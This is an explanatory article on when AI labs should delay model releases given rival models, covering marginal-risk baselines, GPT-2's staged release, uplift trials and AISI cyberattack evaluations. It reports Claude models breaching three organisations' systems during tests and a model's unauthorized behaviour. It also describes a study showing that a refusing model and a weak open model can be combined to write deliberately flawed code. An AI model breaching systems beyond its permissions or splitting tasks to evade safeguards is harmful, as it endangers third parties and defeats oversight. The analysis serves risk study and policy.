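# Release timing of frontier AI models when comparable models are already public

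## What it means to delay a release, and how the question arose

An AI laboratory that has finished training a model must decide who may use it and when. This decision draws the most attention for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), a paper on OpenAI's website, used the term more narrowly, for highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety, but the wider sense is common. The paper also named two difficulties that make timing matter: it is hard to prevent misuse of a model once people have access to it, and hard to stop its capabilities from spreading.

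In the autumn of 2026, two leading laboratories announced delays. OpenAI said in September that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behaviour. In November, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, also announced delays. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether humans lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will hold it back "when something looks wrong".

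Neither company is far ahead of the field. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. So when a laboratory holds a model back, the public, including anyone with bad intentions, can still use models that are fairly close to it in capability.

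### From the end of training to open weights

Training a model produces a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes the options for sharing a model as a gradient from fully closed to fully open, with degrees of partial release in between.

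The path to release usually begins with internal deployment, in which a laboratory uses its own model, for instance to write code, before or without releasing it. The laboratory can stop internal use at any time, but such use can still do harm outside the laboratory. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026) lists several cases in which models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and Anthropic learned only after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs that its Claude models had breached three organisations. Delaying a release does not prevent this kind of harm, because the model is already running.

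In a limited release, the laboratory gives the model only to selected outside organisations or people. It can withdraw access, though Solaiman notes that it cannot fully monitor whether users share their screens or passwords. General release makes the model available to anyone who signs up or pays. Users normally reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The weights stay on the laboratory's servers, so the laboratory can track activity, limit the number of requests, tighten its filters and close accounts. General release is therefore reversible for future use, but withdrawing the model does not remove the code it has already written or undo what competitors have learned from it.

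Nobody can undo an open-weight release. Anyone can download the parameters, and Solaiman points out that users can then weaken or remove the safety controls with little chance that the developer will notice. When OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this irreversibility as a reason for care, saying "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely*).

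A model can also reach this last step by accident. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Any plan to delay therefore depends on the laboratory keeping its weights from being stolen or leaked.

The basic appeal of delay is that it is reversible. A laboratory that waits can still release the model next month, but it cannot withdraw weights it has already published. Delay is not fully reversible, however, because the laboratory cannot recover the months in which the model would have been most useful or furthest ahead of its rivals.

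### Four things called a delay

The word "delay" covers at least four decisions, and they protect against different things.

A laboratory may delay a release to finish its tests. OpenAI postponed a release for this reason in July 2025. Altman said the company needed time for additional safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and did not know how long they would take. A colleague added that OpenAI wanted a model it could be proud of "along every axis", so quality probably played a part as well as safety. Because testing alone does not change the model, it is worth the wait only if the result can change the laboratory's decision.

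Building safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help or acting outside its instructions, changes what people eventually receive, and the benefit can outlast the delay. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, bars deployment of a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. OpenAI's Capabilities Reports assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and its separate Safeguards Reports describe the protections and how the company verified them.

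A laboratory may also give selected users early access to a finished model, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it offered Claude Mythos Preview to defenders of computer systems before the public. The benefit of the delay then depends on what those users do with the extra time.

Postponing training delays a model before it is built, so the laboratory's own staff wait for it along with everyone else. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first phase of training, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said the company wanted better security around its weights and better alignment of the model's behaviour with human values and intentions. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* (2026) that more than 100 additional employees moved to safety projects and that the company set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive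 models.

News coverage tends to conflate these decisions. Lotz (2026) headlined her report *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, while Scripps News headlined its report *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Both described the same essay, which announced both a training delay and a release pause. Scripps News also reported a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses newly trained models in research on future ones, which limits internal deployment but does not delay customers' access.

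The differences also affect what outsiders can check. When selected users already have a finished model, outsiders can at least see that it exists and when others get it, but they can check much less about a postponed training run. *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, objects that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Its author accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. He also observes that new Claude models went on sale in September and November, and that Anthropic held back only some newer models from general release, until the filters against misuse improved.

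### GPT-2 and the idea of staged release

The argument over timing began in earnest with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write coherent paragraphs, which was unusual then. OpenAI built it in four sizes and at first published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media.

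Researchers were used to sharing their models, and many disliked the decision. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that academic language researchers reacted largely negatively, and that some said the model was nothing special and OpenAI was withholding it for publicity.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI then released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. Synced (2019) reported the full model's release on 5 November. OpenAI called this a staged release, meaning that it widened access in steps with a check between them. It could not recall weights once they were public, so the only protection came from withholding what it had not yet published. Between releases,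 its staff monitored online forums, and outside partners studied the larger models under legal agreements.

In their monitoring, Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse in publicly accessible forums and only a few explicit plans. The people discussing it showed little technical understanding, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. The researchers found some interest in spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written code for it. They added that their methods could miss skilled criminal groups and states, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

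OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that GPT-2 could be misused by training it further on extremist texts and generating synthetic propaganda for four ideologies. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's output out of 10. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that the three larger versions had scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, in order of size. The 774-million-parameter version, which scored 6.72, was already public, and OpenAI gave the small increase from that version to the full model as a reason for the release.

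OpenAI also used the delay to develop a defence, a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time. In August it had estimated that a detector would probably need to reach 99.9 to 99.99 per cent for practical use. It published the detector anyway and recommended combining it with human judgment and other signals, such as how quickly an account produces text.

Meanwhile, others were building similar models. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his replica but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers at Brown University, published a similar model, partly to show it could be done. By November other organisations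 had released larger language models than GPT-2. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, saying it wanted to give the community a test case of a full staged release. By then, the remaining delay must have kept little from anyone able to use the other models.

The lack of visible misuse during those nine months could mean that the delay worked, that GPT-2 was of little use to spammers, or that capable misusers went undetected. The 355-million-parameter version had been public since May without visible trouble, which is some evidence that demand was low, though it was also a weaker model. OpenAI could not observe what would have happened if it had released the full model immediately.

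Staged release continued after GPT-2, but the term's meaning changed. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) described OpenAI's aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It recommended outside audits during the stages and suggested that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it after unflattering findings. *Staged release*, a later forum post, notes that most discussion now concerns models that companies offer only through an API. Companies may at first limit the number of users or withhold features such as fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further. The post argues that staging probably matters little when a new model is only slightly better than its predecessors, unless small advances have begun to make catastrophic misuse possible. It also argues that staging is more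 valuable when laboratories are bad at testing and at catching misuse, and that none yet does everything besides staging very well.

### The first Claude

In *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023), Anthropic said that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research rather than release it to the public. It said it had since begun to deploy Claude because the best publicly available models were no longer so far behind.

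In the surrounding passage, Anthropic wrote that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities even when it did not publish its methods. It seems to have worried more about what other developers would do after seeing Claude than about what a criminal would do with it. OpenAI's months of work on GPT-4 before its launch in March 2023 raise the same issue.

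Anthropic's reasoning depends on the internal–public gap, the difference in capability between a laboratory's best internal model and the best model the public can use. When the gap is wide, a release shows the world something new. As other companies close the gap, a release reveals less, so delaying it protects less. However, Anthropic gave no measurement of the gap and did not say how small it had to be to justify a release. It also did not show that keeping Claude private slowed anyone down.

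### The question

Solaiman and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the impact of one decision to publish often depends on what others publish. Before announcing GPT-2, they added, OpenAI had not known whether or how soon other laboratories would release something similar.

The effect of a delay is therefore the difference between the world with it and the world without it, given what rivals have already released. Write *R* for the models already public on the day of the decision and *H* for the harm that follows over some stated period. The effect of a delay of length *d* on expected harm is then

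$$\Delta(d) = \mathbb{E}[H \mid \text{delay of } d, R] - \mathbb{E}[H \mid \text{release now}, R]$$

A negative value means the delay makes people safer. The same subtraction applies to benefits, which a delay usually postpones. Both worlds start from the same *R*, but rivals may react to the delay, so their later releases may differ between the two worlds.

Suppose that fraudsters succeed 100 times a month with existing models and would succeed 110 times with a new one. The extra ten are the new model's marginal risk, the risk it adds relative to a stated baseline, here the best models already public. Delaying the release by three months therefore prevents 30 frauds. If all the fraudsters would have switched to the new model, counting every fraud committed with it would overstate this as 330, because 300 of those would have happened anyway. If a rival releases an equally useful model after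 one month, the delay prevents only the ten frauds in that first month.

Delaying a release can change several things. It withholds some ability from would-be misusers for as long as they lack a substitute model, meaning one already available that would serve them about as well. It gives defenders time to repair software and prepare for attacks, if they know what is coming and act on it. It determines the order in which people get access, and so who has an advantage in the meantime. It postpones what the public can learn only once the model is in use. It may also lead rivals to delay their own models or release them sooner.

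## How to measure what a new model adds to the ones already public

Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, can be written as a subtraction. If *B* stands for the tools people already have and *m* for the new model, then

$$\text{marginal risk of } m = \text{risk}(B + m) - \text{risk}(B)$$

Risk here means expected harm over a fixed period. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), contrasts marginal risk with absolute risk, the total amount of risk. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare, so researchers have little evidence for estimating absolute risk, but they can still compare two models or two groups of people.

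The result should be stated as an amount of harm, not a percentage increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a model that doubles the rate of a very rare crime may do less damage than one that makes a common crime slightly easier.

The formula can't be used until someone chooses the baseline, *B*. Williams and colleagues list several candidates, including human performance on the same task, the models that existed in 2023, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that it is often unclear whether a company's baseline includes its own existing systems or only those of its competitors. If it includes the company's own systems, each model the company releases makes its next one look safer.

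### One model, two verdicts

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming that people have only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

The pre-AI and post-AI baselines can give very different results. In the earlier fraud example, a new model would raise successful frauds from 100 a month to 110. Suppose there would be 40 a month without any AI, and the laboratory refuses to release a model that adds more than 20. The new model passes against the post-AI baseline, where it adds 10 frauds a month, but fails against the pre-AI baseline, where it adds 70.

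Both subtractions are correct, but 60 of the 70 extra frauds already happen with existing models, so holding back the new model would not prevent them. Failing the pre-AI test may be a good reason for banks to tighten their controls, but it does not show that delaying the release would help.

If both tests use the same limit, the pre-AI test is stricter as long as earlier AI has only added harm. The test against the current level can be stricter when earlier AI has also reduced harm. If banks had used AI to cut fraud to 30 cases a month, for example, a new model that would raise it to 55 would add 25 to the current level and fail that test. It would pass the pre-AI test, because 55 is only 15 above the pre-AI level.

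Companies do not always say which comparison they are making. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent on this point. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives examples. At the time, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, before taking safeguards into account. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes, which people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. A finding of little marginal risk would therefore have meant different things at the two companies. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still described the baselines in use as inconsistent.

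Even a careful estimate of risk without AI may not show how much one model adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents numerical models of attacks such as phishing, data theft and ransomware. It first estimates the risk with no significant use of AI, then the risk when every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it. The difference is the contribution of AI as a whole. A laboratory deciding whether to delay one model would need a third estimate, of the risk when attackers use everything except that model.

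A pre-AI baseline makes little sense for dangers that could not exist before AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies heavily on historical frequencies and past cases to estimate the risk without language models, but notes that scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system have no such baseline. A post-AI comparison of how much more likely a new model makes such an event is still possible, though there is hardly any data on the risk with or without that model.

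### Six steps applied to software flaws

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure for estimating marginal risk. The procedure is designed for open-weight models, but its steps suit other releases too. One of the paper's worked examples is automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws in other software.

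The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. In this example, the attackers may be lone hackers, small groups or states, and they want to find exploitable flaws without searching by hand.

The next step is to measure the risk that exists without the model. Attackers have long had tools for finding software flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and sophisticated attackers often use them. Attackers also have a natural advantage because they need only one working flaw, while defenders have to protect against all of them.

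The third step covers existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools on their own software and fix the flaws they find. They also build several layers of protection, so that a flaw in one does not expose everything. Some companies pay outsiders to report flaws.

The analyst does not look for evidence that the model adds anything until the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating vulnerability detection with open-weight models. They had seen advertisements for such tools on the dark web, but could not tell whether the tools used open-weight models. They also considered a different baseline, a closed model whose provider can monitor how customers use it. The closed model's advantage was smaller than it might appear, because a request to find a vulnerability looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or from someone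 who wants to fix it.

The fifth step is to assess how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. The result in this case was encouraging, because researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of a popular fuzzing tool, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

Finally, the analyst states the assumptions. In the example, these are that defenders keep better access to the best detection tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models do not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

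Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for the first use. For the second, altering photographs of real people to make sexual images without their consent, they found considerable marginal risk and few plausible defences. A laboratory therefore cannot describe marginal risk with one figure for a whole class of models. Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They judged those six insufficient to show that open-weight models had increased the risk, but did not call them flawed.

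Kapoor and colleagues reached their verdict on software flaws in February 2024, and the evidence at the fourth step has since changed. The procedure is still useful because it shows which entries to revise. As they acknowledge, it does not produce a release decision, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or account for what is lost by not releasing a model. It also covers only risks that somebody has already thought of.

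### A simulated attack on a company network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has measured how far models can get in a cyberattack by themselves. Its test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports ten attempts at a multi-step attack by each of the leading models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack three times and averaged 22 steps. No model had completed it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Compared with Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview added six steps on average and three complete attacks in ten attempts.

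AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also averaged about 22 steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI had meanwhile received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer checkpoint completed six attacks in ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed three in ten.

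| Comparison on "The Last Ones" | Complete attacks, out of 10 | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| First Mythos Preview checkpoint and Opus 4.6 | 3 against 0 | 22 against 16 |
| First Mythos Preview checkpoint and GPT-5.5 | 3 against 3 | 22 against about 22 |

The first checkpoint added a good deal to what Opus 4.6 could already do and, on this test, nothing to what GPT-5.5 could. Mythos Preview was the same in both comparisons. An estimate of marginal risk goes out of date when its baseline does, so a laboratory that delays a model should repeat the comparison as rivals release theirs.

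The newer checkpoint's lead over GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. If the two models were equally capable and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, the newer checkpoint would have six or more of those successes about 18 per cent of the time. AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which models an attack on an industrial control system, provides stronger evidence of a difference. The newer checkpoint completed it in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed it before.

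Some of AISI's other tests have become too easy to separate the best models. In a set of shorter cyber tasks, six would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process. Two models that complete nearly every task will look equally capable even if one would do better on harder tasks, so a finding of no added risk from such a test is weak evidence.

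The simulations don't measure harm directly either. The attacker starts with access to a small, weakly protected network, nobody defends it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Estimating how much risk six extra steps add would also require knowing how many real networks are this exposed and how many people would attack them if they had the model.

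Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and did not lead to a catastrophe when it launched. The benchmark results suggest that the first checkpoint added little to GPT-5.5. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence, because a modest increase in ordinary break-ins could do serious damage without anyone tracing it to a particular model.

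### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

Testing people as well as models comes closer to measuring uplift, which is how much better someone performs a task with a model than without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran what was then the largest public randomised trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together simulate how a scientist would make a virus from a known genetic sequence.

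The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without language models. The companies' safety classifiers, which filter dangerous requests and answers, were off. Participants worked alone and received training only in safety and in using language models. Assessors judged their results without knowing who had used a model.

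The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues then combined the data from all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate reduction and more than a doubling. Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and those with models succeeded about six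 days earlier. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored stages. Still, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and in one task the models frequently recommended the wrong materials.

The trial is reasonable evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn many novices into capable virologists within eight weeks. It is weaker evidence about later models, and it provides little evidence on whether releasing a new model adds to what people can do with the models they already have. Hong and colleagues gave the control group no access to language models, so they measured uplift against a pre-AI baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that such studies typically compare a model with internet searches, and suggests that comparing it with other available models could be valuable when deciding whether to release it.

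To inform a decision about delaying a release, a trial would have to give the control group the best public models and the other group the unreleased one. If 6.6 per cent of the control group completed the core tasks and the new model made success 1.4 times as likely, researchers would need roughly 1,300 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, with a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The improvement from one generation of models to the next may well be smaller, which would require even more people. Running such a trial before each release would take a long time, so in practice a laboratory has to rely on tests of the models themselves and on expert judgment about what the results mean for human users.

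### An open-weight model before its release

In August 2025 OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which directly compared gpt-oss, an open-weight model the company was preparing to release, with other models. Because anyone can modify an open-weight model, the researchers tested versions they had made as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

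These versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" threshold in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison with o3 showed that gpt-oss was below a level of capability that OpenAI considered dangerous, but it did not establish the marginal risk of publishing the weights. OpenAI can still police the use of o3, so a weaker model without such controls could be more useful to a criminal. Other open-weight models are the better baseline because the same criminal could download and modify any of them. OpenAI found that gpt-oss may be slightly more capable in biology than those models.

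*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) argues that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm may follow, because users can train the model further and weaken its protections. Wallace and colleagues accounted for some of this by testing modified versions, but they could not test techniques that had not yet been invented. The framework also observes that most evaluations of open-weight models still do not compare them systematically with existing tools and closed models.

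### How small increases add up

A developer that compares each model only with the latest ones can approve every release and still lose track of the total. Suppose that the limit for any release is a 10 per cent increase in risk over the models already public, and that twelve releases in a row each add 5 per cent. Each passes easily. If the risk before the first release was *R*₀, the risk after the twelfth is

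$$R_{12} = R_0 \times 1.05^{12} \approx 1.80\,R_0$$

The total has risen by about 80 per cent, although no single release came near the limit. The rise is the same whether one company released all twelve or twelve companies released one each. Williams and colleagues call this gradual rise a "boiling frog" effect, and the Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, and says developers should not justify an open-weight release by comparing it with their previous one.

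A fixed baseline shows the cumulative increase in risk early. If each release raises risk by 5 per cent, the risk after two releases is 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025 times the original, so the second model exceeds a 10 per cent limit.

Stating the limit as an amount of harm also helps, but it takes effect more slowly. If there were 100 frauds a month at the start, the first release would add five a month and the twelfth between eight and nine. A limit of ten extra frauds a month per release would allow all twelve releases and wouldn't block one until the sixteenth, by which time the monthly total would have more than doubled.

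The calculation assumes that nothing else changes between releases. If better defences reduced the risk by 5 per cent after each release, the total after twelve would be about 3 per cent lower than at the start. The total can therefore stay stable despite small increases, but confirming this requires measuring it, which is hard for outsiders at present. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers on whether they define the level of risk they will tolerate in terms that others can verify, and all scored below 25 per cent.

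### The case for comparing with current models

A fixed baseline is a poor guide to when a particular model should be released. Suppose that twelve releases have already raised the risk to 80 per cent above the baseline, and a laboratory has a thirteenth model that would add no risk. If the limit is 10 per cent above the baseline, the laboratory must hold the model back, even though the delay would prevent no harm and people would lose whatever benefits the model offered. Once the public models exceed the limit, every later model fails the test unless it brings the total back down, so the test can no longer distinguish a harmless release from a dangerous one.

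The post-AI baseline measures only what the laboratory's own decision changes, so it does make that distinction. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a company may be unable to keep to fixed standards if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

Other fields also commonly compare new systems with existing ones. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the current state of the art. The analogy is imperfect, because a new train often replaces an old one, while a new AI model usually joins the models already in use. A new model may therefore increase the total risk even if it is no more dangerous than the existing ones.

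Critics also object to how developers use the concept. In the forum discussion *Marginal risk is BS*, one participant complains that it has become an institutional justification for unacceptable risks. Another comment suggests that, with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply disputes this with an example in which three developers are trying to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. Each has an 80 per cent chance of reaching a level that could kill everyone, but only a 10 per cent chance of having made its system safe enough. The first to reach that level decides the outcome.

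On these assumptions the chance of disaster is about 89 per cent. If one developer withdraws and the others carry on, it falls to about 86 per cent. Each of the three can truthfully claim that its participation adds only about three percentage points, yet if all three withdrew, the whole risk would disappear. The same arithmetic applies to releases. When several laboratories have similar models ready, a delay by one may achieve little, but a delay by all would achieve a great deal. The post-AI figure is the right one for a laboratory acting alone, but a government that can set rules for every laboratory should look at the combined effect.

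*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk before it becomes unacceptable. In the fraud example, a laboratory could publish both that its new model would add 10 frauds a month and that the total would then be 70 a month higher than without AI.

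## When an available rival model cancels the risk of a release, and when it does not

Suppose a criminal wants help with a fraud, and a model that gives good help is already on sale. A second company then finishes a model that would help equally well. If the company holds it back, the criminal uses the first model and the fraud goes ahead. On this argument, the delay has no benefit, and it deprives the second company's honest customers of a useful product.

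An equation makes the assumptions easier to see. For a given misuser, let *q*(*S*) be the chance of success with access to a set of models *S*. As before, *R* stands for the models already public and *m* for the new one. Withholding *m* does nothing to stop this person if

$$q(R \cup \{m\}) = q(R)$$

The two sides are equal whenever the misuser picks the single most helpful model available and some model in *R* helps at least as much as the new model, *m*. The conclusion then follows logically, however dangerous *m* is.

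"Helpful" has to mean the help a person can actually get from a model after any filters have blocked dangerous requests. Tests may use versions of a model that the public cannot access. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 but planned to offer a version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small, separately approved group, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's blog commentary on the release.

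Price also matters, because a cheaper model can add risk even when it scores no higher than one already available. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives results from a general capability index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's two November models, scored 57, about level with September's GPT-6 Astra, but cost $1.01 per task, against $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra. Someone with a fixed budget could therefore run about six times as many tasks with Sol, which matters for a crime that depends on volume, such as phishing.

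### What a misuser would have to know and do

In a 2025 brief, Williams and colleagues examined whether a company can weaken its safeguards because a competitor's equally capable model has weaker ones. They listed three conditions under which the total risk of misuse would stay the same. These conditions also apply to release dates because ending a delay, like weakening safeguards, makes more help available to people.

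An available rival model cancels the risk of a release only if bad actors know that the rival exists and can do the job. Williams and colleagues question whether they would know this. Information about a model's dangerous capabilities may not be public, and a bad actor may use the best-known model even if another would help more.

Switching between models must also be easy and inexpensive. It probably is in most cases, they write, but models differ in how much computing power they need and how hard they are to set up. Moving from a hosted model to an open-weight one can be especially difficult and expensive, because users have to run it themselves or find someone who will.

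The last condition is that the misuser gains nothing by using the two models together. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because models have different strengths.

The first two conditions can hold for some people and fail for others, so a rival model may cancel only part of the risk. Suppose 100 people would misuse a new model, and an equally helpful rival is already public. If 80 of them know about the rival and 72 of those would use it instead, those 72 will do the same harm even if the new model is delayed. The delay stops the other 28 for as long as it lasts.

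Those 28 are probably less skilled than the rest, since they don't know what is on the market or can't set up an unfamiliar model. Stopping them may prevent much less than 28 per cent of the harm from a crime that only experts can carry out, but they may be the people who matter when the danger comes from giving novices new abilities. Williams and colleagues offer reasons to doubt the conditions, but no data on how misusers choose between models, so a laboratory would have to estimate these shares for each threat.

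### Using two models together

The evidence on combining models comes from an experiment that is now old for this field. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) is based on the observation that many harmful tasks mix difficult but innocent work with easy but malicious work. A leading model will do the innocent part because nothing about the request looks wrong, and a weaker model with poor safeguards can then do the malicious part. A misuser can therefore complete a task that neither model could or would have done alone, without breaking through the leading model's safeguards.

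In one test, the researchers wanted programs that worked but contained a deliberate security flaw. They used 300 cases, made from 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each. The leading models were Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, in increasing order of capability. The weaker models were five open-weight models from Meta and Mistral. To check that combining models mattered, and not just dividing the task into steps, they also had each model attempt the divided task alone.

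The Claude models nearly always refused the openly malicious request, while the weaker models usually complied but often wrote poor code. Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 2 70B used together succeeded in about 43 per cent of cases, compared with at most 3 per cent for Llama alone and none for Opus alone.

The results also allow a comparison closer to a decision about delay. Suppose that Haiku is already public and the question is what Opus adds:

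| Weaker model | Success alone (best method) | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 42.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 24.3% | 31.3% |

Once a capable model was available for the harmless part of the work, a better one added fairly little. For Llama 2 70B, most of the increase came with Haiku, and replacing Haiku with Opus added less than four percentage points. The largest gains from that replacement, seven to eight points with the two Mistral models, were borderline statistically significant.

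This finding weakens the third objection to the substitution argument but does not remove it. A new model creates a dangerous combination only if it does something that no public model does well enough. Haiku could evidently handle these questions, which were at the level of an advanced programming class. If only the newest model could do the innocent part of a harder task, withholding that model would prevent the combination.

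The experiment is stronger evidence against a different argument for early release, that a model is safe to release because it refuses harmful requests. Opus refused harmful requests but still contributed to harmful tasks when combined with another model. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend testing models in combination and repeating the tests after release, because a later model from another company can make an older one more dangerous.

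They obtained similar results for explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative social media posts. But Claude 3 Opus had helped to write the programming questions, and another language model, GPT-4, judged the answers. The researchers acknowledged that human experts would have been better judges, but argued that errors in judging were unlikely to explain a jump as large as the one from 3 to 43 per cent. Smaller differences, including those between Haiku and Opus, are less reliable.

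### Accidents and loss of control

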